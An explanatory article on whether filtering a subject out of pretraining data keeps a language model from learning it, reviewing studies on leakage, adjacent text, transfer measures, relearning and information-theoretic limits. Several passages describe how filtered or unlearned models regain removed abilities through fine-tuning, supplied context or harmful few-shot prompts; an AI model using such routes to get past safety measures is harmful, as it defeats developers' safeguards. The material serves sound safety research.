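# How much related training text lets a language model rebuild a capability that was filtered out

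## What a data filter removes and what it leaves

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers pretrain it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well what comes next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes pretraining as the stage in which models develop their core knowledge, and often the one that takes the most data and computation. Developers who do not want a model to be good at some subject can use data filtering, which removes text on that subject before pretraining starts.

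Filtering out one subject leaves related subjects in the training data. A collection of text without virology still contains cell biology and immunology, and one without a given programming language still contains others. A model trained on the remaining text may recover some of the missing ability, and the more it recovers, the less effective the filter is.

### Pretraining, loss and filters

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, write the probability of a text as a product of guesses, each one conditional on everything before it:

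$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Researchers can compute the loss on any text, including medical articles alone, to measure how badly a model predicts medical text.

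A language model learns whatever regularities help it predict text, regardless of subject. A regularity that helps with medical text often helps with biology text too, so the model can still learn it from the biology text after a filter removes the medical text.

Most filters in use are designed to keep out junk rather than to remove a capability. For safety, most developers apply only simple rules, such as lists of web addresses or swear words, that remove a small amount of harmful text, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Even the case for quality filters may weaken as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computation, unfiltered data worked best, because large models learned useful information even from very noisy pages. That finding concerns general performance, so it is weak evidence against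 a filter with a narrow target. But it suggests that a large model might learn from the scraps such a filter misses.

To keep a language model from learning a capability, researchers choose a target domain, the subject or skill to be removed, and filter text about it out of the training data. They leave in adjacent content, which is text outside the target domain that shares facts, concepts or methods with it. They then train a filtered model from scratch on the remaining text and compare it with an unfiltered baseline, a model of the same design trained on all the text.

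O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for biology related to weapons. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that an earlier project had marked as relevant, and used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of them. The final list held 6,178 terms. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms without further checks, and roughly 92% of the pretraining documents fell into this group. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version ran them through a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a document belongs to the target domain, and removed only those that scored above a threshold.

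On one labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. The strict filter therefore deleted a lot of harmless text, some of it related to the target. This makes any result harder to interpret, because a filtered model may do badly due to losing the target text or the related text.

Filtering single tokens avoids part of that loss. A document filter has to keep or drop an entire news story on indoor farming, even if only one sentence is about salmonella. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology by filtering only the medical words and phrases. In one method, loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for what follows but is not trained to predict it. In the other, removal, a blank placeholder replaces the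 token. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still form a useful internal representation of words it only reads.

### Four ways an ability can come back

If a filtered model does better on the target domain than it could with no knowledge of that domain, one explanation is leakage, meaning target-domain text that the filter missed. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), the training text for a 7-billion-parameter model still contained 259,000 tokens of the programming language Rust after filtering to remove it. Unfiltered training text contains that much Rust in 117 million tokens.

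To test how classifier errors affect filtering, Rathi and Radford took their best classifier, which disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped some of its labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the share of flipped labels is *r*, the new error rate is 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*), so flipping one label in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less. The most likely cause is the medical text that the flipped labels let through, since the flips also removed harmless tokens, which should if anything make the model worse.

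The ability can also come from adjacent content. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical *knowledge*, while they want to remove any text that improves medical *ability*. Some passages improve that ability without containing medical knowledge, and the classifier will let them through.

A model trained on filtered data also learns general language and reasoning skills. These let it infer the right answers to some questions in a field it was never trained on.

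Finally, someone may supply the missing material after pretraining, either in the prompt or through further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the work, the filtered model scored almost at chance without the abstract and near the baseline with it. The filter had removed facts, but the model could still use them when they were supplied.

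Only adjacent content and general skill are relevant to how far related text can replace the removed text. Leakage is a fault in the filter that better labels would reduce, and material supplied later is itself target-domain text. Better labels would not help against an ability that a model builds from adjacent content. To address that, a developer would have to widen the target domain and give up text that is useful for other things.

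Many studies report a single score that combines the effects of leakage and substitution. For example, 17.6% of the Rust written by the Rust-filtered model compiled, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. The leaked Rust, the other programming languages in the corpus and general competence could each have contributed to the 17.6%, but we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

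### GPT-2's French

GPT-2's ability to translate is the best-known case of an ability surviving a filter, and it shows how easy it is to confuse the routes. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 8 million web pages (40 gigabytes) that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. They deliberately removed non-English pages, then tested the model on translation and were surprised to find that it could translate a little.

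BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically derived dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, better than several earlier systems that had learned without translated examples, but the best such system at the time scored 33.5.

A language detector found 10 megabytes of French left in WebText. That was one part in 4,000 of the dataset, and about a five-hundredth of the French text that researchers then commonly used to train translation systems. Much of it was inside English pages, and some came with a translation. One page quotes a Canadian politician's post in French and gives the English in the same sentence, and another remarks that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". Sentences like these are far more useful for learning to translate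 than their length suggests.

GPT-2 learned some French from French text that the filter had missed, so this is leakage, not reconstruction of French from English. Rathi and Radford (Alec Radford, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper) draw the same lesson and use the case to argue for filtering tokens, because a filter that keeps or removes entire pages will always let such fragments through.

Leakage does not account for the whole score. The paper attributes the better result when translating into English to the model's very strong command of English, which is general skill. The prompts also included pairs of English and French sentences to demonstrate the task, which is material supplied later. Separating these contributions would have required training a second GPT-2 without the 10 megabytes, and the paper describes no such run. GPT-2's French is therefore very weak evidence that a model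 can rebuild a language from related text, and better evidence of how little target text a large model needs.

### Knowledge, skill and propensity

Whether a filter works may also depend on whether it is meant to remove knowledge, a skill, or a propensity. Knowledge consists of facts, such as the usual dose of a drug. A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure, such as translating a sentence or writing a program that runs. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, and a model needs no special information to show one.

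O'Brien and colleagues drew a distinction of this kind because their own results, in which filtering suppressed biological knowledge, seemed to clash with two earlier papers. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on the raw data and 43.8% for one trained on only the safest text. It fell to 33.6% when the researchers added harmful passages rewritten with explanations, and to 20.0% when they also added examples of refusals and moral instruction.

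In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, a model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 and the clean model 41.4. The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote. With weak steering, the 4chan model's score fell to 16.3 and the clean model's only to 36.3. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to steer away from.

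To reconcile these findings, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but fails against propensities. They tested the claim about propensities on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model resisted harmful retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and a few bad examples in the prompt could make it behave harmfully substantially more easily. They caution that both models are small.

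The hypothesis is plausible, but the toxicity results support it less directly than they may seem to. Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic until it was steered, so leaving out 4chan did reduce the propensity to produce toxic text. It also made that propensity harder to reduce further, which is different from a filtered ability returning. Some of the test prompts were also toxic, so a model that continued them with more toxic text already had part of the material in the prompt.

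Rathi and Radford suggest a reason for this contrast. Nearly every word in a toxic sentence also occurs in ordinary writing, so a model learns those words whatever the filter removes, whereas many medical terms rarely occur outside medical text. On this view, a propensity such as toxicity is hard to filter because almost the whole corpus is related to it.

Skills fall between the two, and the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about them. Rust programming, for example, involves precise rules that are specific to Rust and found in few documents, but loops, functions and the habit of breaking a problem into steps appear in every programming language. If related text can replace target text for any capability, it is most likely to do so for skills like this one.

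### What a harmless test can measure

Researchers can hardly publish tests of how well a model helps build a weapon, and small models would fail such tests anyway. Researchers therefore use a proxy benchmark, a harmless test that stands in for the dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford use medicine as their proxy. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that specialists consider a precondition for misuse but not dangerous in itself. A low score is evidence that a model lacks those facts. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could plan or carry out laboratory work, which the test is not designed to measure.

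Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average, and only the part of a score above 25% can count as knowledge. A fall from 50% to 37.5% therefore halves the model's above-chance score, though its total score drops by only a quarter.

Some of that gap doesn't reflect knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, apparently because the question writers took more care over the correct option. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models got 50% to 55% right. All three were correct on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing.

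Two stricter versions of the test deal with this. One drops the 405 questions and keeps the remaining 868. The other, a cloze test, never shows the options together. Instead, the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and the most probable one counts as its choice. The two versions lead to different conclusions about the same model. The strict filter lowered the score on the 868 questions from about 43% to 35%, which is still well above chance, since luck could add only about three points. It lowered the cloze score from 36% to 24%, which is no better than chance.

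Judging what adjacent content can replace requires knowing where the ten remaining points come from. They could reflect biology that the model pieced together from permitted text, biology that got through the filter, or skill at comparing four options and discarding the odd ones. The cloze result suggests test-taking skill, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it also explains some of their other multiple-choice results. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the filtered model and the baseline by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

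O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's keywords from papers in the same collection used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test. A developer who has to guess which facts matter, with no list of questions to work back from, should expect to miss more of them.

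## How to measure whether one kind of text can replace another

The most direct way to find out how much of a subject survives a filter is to compare the filtered model with the unfiltered baseline. If $\ell$ is the loss on text from the target domain that neither model has seen, the measure is the gap:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{filtered}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}}$$

Test scores allow the same comparison, once researchers subtract what guessing would earn.

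A gap in loss can come from something other than missing knowledge of the subject. A model that has never seen a medical journal predicts journal articles badly partly because it doesn't know how they are laid out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to switch subjects on and off inside one model, and used filtered models for comparison. They kept general scientific papers in every model's training text and processed them the same way as the specialist papers, so that a gap would reflect the subject and not the formatting. A filtered model may also be worse at everything, so Rathi and Radford measured loss on medicine, on biology and on papers from unrelated fields. A rise on all three would suggest this problem.

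The gap also shows what the filter cost the model, but not what adjacent content contributed. Finding that out takes a third model, trained with neither the target text nor the adjacent content. Substitutability can then be written as a share:

$$S = \frac{\ell_{\text{neither}} - \ell_{\text{filtered}}}{\ell_{\text{neither}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the loss is 2.2 with neither kind of text, 1.8 with adjacent content only and 1.7 with both, adjacent content alone accounts for 0.4 of the possible 0.5 reduction, or 80%. Measuring this requires another full pretraining run, and the compute needed limits the whole approach. Roland and colleagues, for example, trained their smaller models three times each from different random starts, but trained the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter versions only once.

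### Compute ratio and compute slowdown

A loss gap of 0.1 is hard to interpret because loss falls ever more slowly as training goes on. Early in a run a model gains 0.1 in minutes, and near the end the same gain may take most of the budget. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into compute. They ask how far into its own training the unfiltered baseline was when it had the loss that the other model ends with. If $L(s)$ is the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps, and $L^{-1}$ reads that curve backwards from loss to steps, the compute ratio is

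$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{filtered}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

The compute slowdown is its inverse, 1/CR.

Suppose the baseline's loss on medical text follows $1.5 + 2.0\,C^{-0.2}$, where $C$ is compute in arbitrary units. The 1.5 is a floor, set by unpredictability in the text that no amount of training removes. At $C = 100{,}000$ the second term is 0.2, so the baseline ends at 1.7. A filtered model that ends at 1.8 is 0.3 above the floor. The baseline reached the same loss when $C^{-0.2}$ was 0.15, at about 13,200 units, or 13% of its training compute.

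| Final loss | Baseline compute with the same loss | Compute ratio | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 100,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.8 | 13,169 | 13% | 7.6 |
| 1.9 | 3,125 | 3% | 32 |
| 2.0 | 1,024 | 1% | 98 |

These slowdowns are so large because only the loss above the floor counts, and the formula raises it to a high power. With floor $E$ and exponent $\alpha$,

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{\ell_{\text{filtered}} - E}{\ell_{\text{baseline}} - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

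A modest difference in loss can correspond to a very large slowdown. A loss of 1.9 is only 12% higher than 1.7, but it is twice as far above the floor of 1.5. With an exponent of 0.2, that doubling means a slowdown of 2^5, or 32. If the exponent were 0.1, the slowdown would be 1,024.

The choice of unit can also reverse a reader's impression of how well the filter worked, even when the figures are correct. In the earlier example with losses of 2.2, 1.8 and 1.7, adjacent content delivered 80% of the benefit when measured in loss, but on this curve the same filtered model has a compute ratio of only 13%.

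The ratio depends on how researchers fit the baseline's loss curve. Roland and colleagues recorded the baseline's loss about 100 times at equal intervals during training and fitted $L(s) = A(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$. This curve has no floor above zero, so it can give a ratio above 1 for a model that ends with a lower loss than the baseline. A filtered model usually ends at a loss the baseline reached earlier in training, so its ratio comes from within the recorded curve and should be fairly reliable. Very low ratios are less reliable because, with 100 evenly spaced measurements, a ratio under 1% falls before about the first measurement.

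Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with a series of finished baseline models of different sizes, and interpolate between them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a slowdown of over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. They trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so compute grows with the square of size, and their largest model used roughly 900 times the compute of their smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a baseline smaller than any in that range. The figure seems to come from extending the line past the data, so it should probably be read only as "thousands".

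Slowdowns from the two methods are not comparable either. A small model trained to the end reaches a given loss with less compute than a large model stopped early, so the same filtered model will show a larger slowdown when compared with finished small models than with checkpoints from one long run.

Neither version separates leakage from general skill and adjacent content, and a test score doesn't either. Roland and colleagues removed stories about deadlines and time limits from a training set of children's stories, and the filtered model still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on stories about those topics. A small model can learn most of what it needs to predict such a story from any other children's stories.

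### Effective data transferred

An older measure is expressed in amounts of text instead of compute. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on English and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the additional Python that a Python-only model would have needed to match the fine-tuned model's loss. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, $D_T$ was about a thousand times the size of the fine-tuning data.

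Across many sizes, the results fit a simple formula:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on English, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. The formula gives about 140 million characters for the 40-million-parameter model, half of what the researchers read off the curves, so it is best used for order-of-magnitude estimates. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies $D_T$ by 2.4. The same English text therefore replaces more Python in a larger model, which is a reason to expect substitution to grow with model size.

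Hernandez and colleagues also tried a pretraining mix that was half English and half code in other programming languages, such as C and Java. This resembles what a filter would leave if it removed Python but kept related languages. With almost no Python to fine-tune on, pretraining on the mix substituted for about ten times as much Python as pretraining on English alone. The advantage shrinks as more Python becomes available, and is just under four times at 300,000 characters, based on the two fitted formulas. The researchers had expected more than a tenfold gain. They concluded that, in their setting, training on Python is much better than training on other programming languages.

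The researchers also tested for leakage. Before any fine-tuning, the larger English-trained models predicted Python about as well as if they had learned from an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text, and that much Python might have been hidden in it. The researchers therefore added exactly 0.3% of Python to the pretraining text. If hidden Python explained the result, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, and they inferred that most of the original ability was real transfer. The check is indirect, since they did not search for the hidden Python and remove it. The added Python was worth about three and a half times its own length, so a little target text counts for more in a model that has read a lot of other text. This makes it hard to separate the contributions of leakage and adjacent content, because they don't simply add up.

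The formula is flawed for studying filters because it makes $D_T$ zero when $D_F$ is zero, although the models clearly could predict some Python without fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by treating one character of fine-tuning data as none. The fit also holds only when Python is scarce, and it covers a single target. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they were pretrained on English than if they were trained from scratch.

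*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term that bears more closely on filters. It describes the loss after fine-tuning as

$$L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining text, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning text and $E$ the floor. As $p$ grows, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero and $G$, the transfer gap, stays. It is the part of the deficit that no amount of pretraining text removes. A developer would like to know $G$ for each dangerous subject and the text left around it. Unfortunately this formula also fails at zero, where $f^{-\beta}$ is infinite.

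### Exchange rates between languages

Human languages are convenient for studying substitution because there are many of them, with known family relationships. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models on one language and on pairs of languages in equal parts. They noted the loss of a one-language model after $d_{\text{mono}}$ tokens, which they set at 42 billion, and then counted the tokens $d_{\text{bi}}$ that a two-language model needed to reach the same loss on the target language. Their transfer score simplifies to

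$$\text{score} = 2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}$$

A score of 0 means the two-language model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the other language contributed nothing. A score of 1 means it needed only 42 billion, so the other language was as good as the target language. At a score of 0.5, it would need 63 billion tokens, and the 31.5 billion in the other language would replace 10.5 billion in the target language, a ratio of three to one.

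Most scores were well below that. Pairs of languages that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that don't averaged −0.39, so on average a second language slowed the model down. Closely related languages did help each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. Larger models gained slightly more from good partners and lost much less to bad ones.

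The full table covers 38 languages and 1,444 pairs, but Longpre and colleagues measured only about 90 pairs directly. They estimated the others by fine-tuning one multilingual model on each language in turn and recording how its loss changed on the rest. In cross-checks on the measured pairs, these estimates accounted for 85% of the variation. They seem accurate enough to show broad patterns, but the estimate for any one pair could be quite wrong.

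How much one language helped another also poorly predicted help in the other direction, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. Programming languages show a similar asymmetry. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained models on pairs drawn from seven programming languages and found that Python helped the others more than they helped Python. Their comparison is more lenient than the one for human languages. Each model trained on 64 billion tokens of its target language, mixed with an equal amount of either another language or the same text repeated, so a positive result means only that adding new text in a related language works better than repeating the target-language text. Researchers who want to know what happens when Python is removed still have to measure how much other languages help Python, because they can't infer it from how much Python helps Java.

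Longpre and colleagues then built exchange rates into a formula for loss. Leaving out a correction for repeated text, it is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}$$

$D_t$ is the amount of text in the target language. Each $\tau_i$ is the value of one token of language $i$, measured in tokens of the target language, and $\tau_{\text{other}}$ is a common rate for all remaining languages. The formula explained 98% of the variation in loss on held-out runs, compared with 70% when it included only the target language.

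This formula assumes that if a language has a positive $\tau$, enough text in it can make up for any shortage of target text, even a complete absence. That assumption matters a great deal for filters, and a transfer gap $G$ would make it false. Both assumptions can describe models trained on some target text, but they make different predictions for models trained on none. The two-language runs behind the transfer scores always included the target language, so they can't show which assumption is correct.

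### Formulas for mixtures of subjects

Developers face a similar problem when they decide how much code, science and web text to put in a training mix, and researchers have produced several formulas to help them. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) predict the loss on a target domain from the share $h_i$ of each kind of text:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i\,h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

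A large $C_i$ means that domain $i$ helps with the target. The formula gives a finite loss even when the target's own share is zero, and that loss is in effect a forecast of how a filtered model would do. Shukor and colleagues fitted the formula on small models and then predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters, with average errors of 0.3% to 2.5% depending on the kind of text.

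Such errors matter little when choosing a mixture, but more when judging a filter. In the worked example above, an error of 2% at a loss of 1.7 changes the implied compute by a factor of about 2.2. More importantly, every domain made up at least about a tenth of each mixture used for fitting, so a forecast for a mixture that leaves out a domain lies outside the data. The formula allows for a target that is not among the training domains, and fitting it that way would answer the question about filters more directly.

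The choice of formula also matters when the share of target text is near zero. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) compares the formula of Shukor and colleagues with an exponential one by Ye and colleagues. If $\gamma$ for the target domain is below 1, the loss in the first formula drops very steeply with the first trace of target text. The exponential formula has no such drop. Two researchers using different formulas could therefore fit the same mixtures about equally well and still disagree about how much harm a small leak does.

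Dai and Zheng offer an explanation for why these formulas work. They assume that domains share their most common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, and differ in their rare, specialized ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills, so the specialized skills of different domains compete for it. If they are right, an exchange rate reflects both what the other text teaches and the room it takes up, so a negative score between two languages doesn't necessarily mean that one contains nothing useful about the other.

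Although their model treats the rare skills of different domains as separate, its predictions on artificial data stayed accurate even when domains shared up to 40% of those skills. This makes the model dependable for planning a mixture, but a good fit is weak evidence about whether specialized knowledge overlaps between subjects, which is what someone designing a filter most needs to know.

### Tracing an ability to documents

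All these measures treat a domain as a block. Data attribution instead tries to find the particular pieces of training text behind a model's output. A common tool is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on some test text $q$ would change if training had given slightly more weight to a document $z$:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla \ell(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The term $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly increases the model's loss on the document, and $\nabla \ell(q)$ is the same for the test text. If they point the same way, learning from the document also improves the prediction of the test text, and the score is positive. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate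 it.

The formula doesn't take subject matter into account, so a chemistry textbook can score highly on a medical question, and so can a page that only demonstrates a useful way of reasoning. Rathi and Radford cite 2023 influence estimates by Grosse and colleagues to support their caveat that a classifier for medical knowledge misses some of the text that builds medical ability. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence varies a lot from token to token within one document, which is part of the case for filtering tokens. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers might one day filter by influence instead of by topic.

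Attribution has a serious weakness as a measure of substitution because the scores usually describe a model that has trained on the target text. If a medical textbook and a biology textbook both explain how a cell makes proteins, the biology book may get little credit, because the model would have learned the same thing without it. After a filter removes the medical book, the biology book becomes the only source and matters much more. Attribution can also overstate a biology text's value if the text is useful only to a model that already knows some medicine. The formula also estimates the effect of a tiny change in one document's weight, whereas a filter deletes thousands of related documents together. High scores outside the target domain are good clues about which adjacent content to investigate, but they don't show what a filtered model could do with it.

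### Relearning

Researchers can also measure what a filtered model lacks by teaching it the missing subject and seeing how long it takes. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text until the loss matched that of the unfiltered baseline. If $\ell(D)$ is the filtered model's loss after $D$ tokens of this training, the measure is

$$D_{\text{relearn}} = \min\{D : \ell(D) \le \ell_{\text{baseline}}\}$$

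usually divided by the amount of pretraining. They picked the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, that reached the baseline in the fewest steps.

Roland and colleagues fix the amount of training instead. They fine-tuned every model on 512 passages of the removed subject, about half a million tokens, and recalculated the compute ratio at the best point. This takes less compute but makes models of different sizes harder to compare. For their 800-million-parameter model, half a million tokens is a little over 1% of the roughly 40 million tokens removed for each subject. If the removed text grows in proportion to model size, the same half million tokens would be about 20% for their smallest model and 0.2% for their largest. Some of the apparent gain in robustness with scale therefore comes from the test itself, which Roland and colleagues say they expected.

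Relearning can show whether an ability is missing or only hidden. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a subject. Their unlearned model started with a substantially higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so by loss alone it seemed to know the least. But at the largest model size, it needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to catch up as the model trained with token removal, so the knowledge was evidently still there.

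However, the measure doesn't separate how much a model has to learn from how fast it learns. If two filtered models have equally little medical knowledge but one was trained on much more biology, that one will probably learn medicine faster, because it already has concepts to attach the new facts to. Its short relearning time might then wrongly suggest that the filter left medical knowledge behind. Model size also affects relearning time, since larger models learn more from the same text, as Hernandez and colleagues found for Python. Measuring how fast the same models learn an unrelated subject would help distinguish general learning speed from preparation specific to medicine.

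Relearning is an acceptable test when the worry is that someone will retrain a released model, because the total effort matters then, regardless of why it is small. But without other tests, relearning is hard to interpret as evidence of what a model has reconstructed from adjacent content, because the fine-tuning text itself supplies the missing subject.

### From loss to usable ability

Almost everything above relies on loss because it gives a usable signal at every model size. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models scored so poorly on medical exams, even when trained on all the medical text, that filtering made no visible difference.

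Loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens in a specialist article are ordinary words. In sentences that Roland and colleagues picked as illustrations, filtering left the loss on common words almost unchanged and raised it on terms such as "latency" and "fission". If one token in twenty is such a term, and only the loss on those terms rises, by 2, the average rises by only 0.1, even though the model now gives the right term about a seventh of its former probability. A small gap in average loss may therefore hide a large drop in specific knowledge. Rathi and Radford reduced the problem by removing non-medical tokens from their medical test text, which is another reason not to compare their figures with those of Roland and colleagues.

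Loss can also exaggerate how much capability a model lacks. A model trained with loss masking is never trained to predict medical words, so it will almost inevitably score badly on medical text, however much it has understood. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, so they also gave their largest models multiple-choice exams and open questions.

The measures are only loosely connected. Token removal and document filtering produced slowdowns that differ by a factor of more than 200, yet both kinds of model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Once a model scores near chance, the exam can't detect further decline, though the loss can keep rising. Open questions separated the two methods better. They also showed that a model can use medical vocabulary without knowing what it means, as when one filtered model answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

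Tasks with many steps may be more sensitive than any of these tests. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake in about 60% of attempts. At 85% per step, the rate falls to about 20%. A moderate loss of knowledge could make a long procedure fail, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes.

Roland and colleagues report only loss. They call it a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks but concede that it may not give a complete picture. This limitation probably matters more for filtered models than for ordinary ones. A filtered model writes as fluently as its baseline but has a gap in one subject, so a relation between loss and ability that holds for evenly trained models may not hold for filtered ones.

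## What theory says can be derived from related material

Theory can set limits on what any model, whatever its size or training method, could do with a given body of text, whereas a measurement describes only what one filtered model did with it.

### Information sets a ceiling

A filtered model can recover a missing fact only if the remaining text carries some information about it. The data-processing inequality makes this exact. Let $T$ be the target, such as the answer to a question in the removed subject, $A$ the text that remains after filtering, and $M$ the trained model. If everything in $M$ that bears on $T$ came through $A$, then

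$$I(T; M) \le I(T; A)$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Training can lose information about the target but can't add any.

An unlisted seven-digit telephone number, chosen at random, holds about 23 bits of information. If nothing in the remaining text depends on the number, any model can only guess it, with a one in ten million chance of being right. If the text gives the owner's neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood fixes the first three digits, the model gains about 10 bits and its chance rises to one in ten thousand. More training on the same text won't raise that chance further.

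A model that learned to multiply from other examples can work out that 4,817 × 3,926 is 18,911,542, even if that multiplication appears nowhere in its training text, because the two factors and the rule for multiplying determine the answer.

Many technical facts fall between these cases. Octane, for example, sits between heptane and nonane in a family of similar compounds. Heptane boils at about 98 °C and nonane at about 151 °C, and their midpoint, 124.5 °C, is a good estimate of octane's actual boiling point of about 126 °C. A more exact value requires better theory or a measurement. This fits the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works best against precise knowledge, at least where that knowledge is arbitrary.

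Nobody can calculate $I(T;A)$ for a real collection of text, so the inequality can't be used to score an actual filter. It is also trivial for mathematics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only random things carry information in Shannon's theory. A theorem is not random, so both sides of the inequality are zero.

### Computation is a separate limit

Text can completely determine a fact that is still impractical to work out from it. For example, the product of two primes determines both primes, but finding them can take too much computation. Trying small divisors of 8,051 soon gives 83 and 97. For a product with 600 digits, the same method could take around $10^{300}$ attempts. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but these are still too slow in practice for a product of that size if its primes are well chosen.

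Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. For an actual reader they are nearly worthless. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use:

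$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss on $Y$ that any predictor in the family can reach given $X$. The second, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is how much $X$ lowers that loss compared with no input ($\varnothing$). Decrypting a message raises $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ from almost nothing to a useful amount, so Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful interpretation, that processing makes existing information easier to use but doesn't create any.

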